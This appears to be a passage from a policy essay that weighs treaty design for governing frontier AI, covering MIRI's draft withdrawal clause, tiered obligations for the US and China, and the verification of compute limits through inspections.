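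MIRI's draft goes much further, requiring a departing state to give 12 months' notice and have its large chip clusters removed or disabled. If the state then worked toward superintelligence, other members could sabotage or attack its facilities. A small state might give in to such threats. But a state that feels strong enough to leave is unlikely to give up its chips as it does so, and attacking a nuclear power could itself cause a catastrophe. The withdrawal objection therefore has no adequate reply when the state is powerful and self-sufficient.

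The United States and China would be in the heavier tier from the first day, so automatic graduation would mostly apply to other states. Both would gain from a rule that stopped a third country from quietly catching up under lighter duties. Great powers might still refuse any automatic rule, and the United States has already disabled the WTO's appeals body, whose rulings it disliked. But the two countries are more likely to resist inspections and the possibility that other members could change the lines between tiers.

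*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that limits on frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. If both papers are right, both governments have a reason to accept inspections, provided each can check on the other. But a leader who expects to win the race, or who doubts that the other side will comply, may still reject restraint even when it is the rational choice for the country.

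Drafters could make acceptance easier by naming the two countries in the heavier tier, so that neither had to argue over whether it had crossed a line. Drafters could also require both countries' consent to change the lines, as MIRI's draft does, but either country could then block a change to an outdated line. If both stayed out, the clause would cover countries with only about a tenth of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. If only one stayed out, the other would have little reason to let inspectors in.
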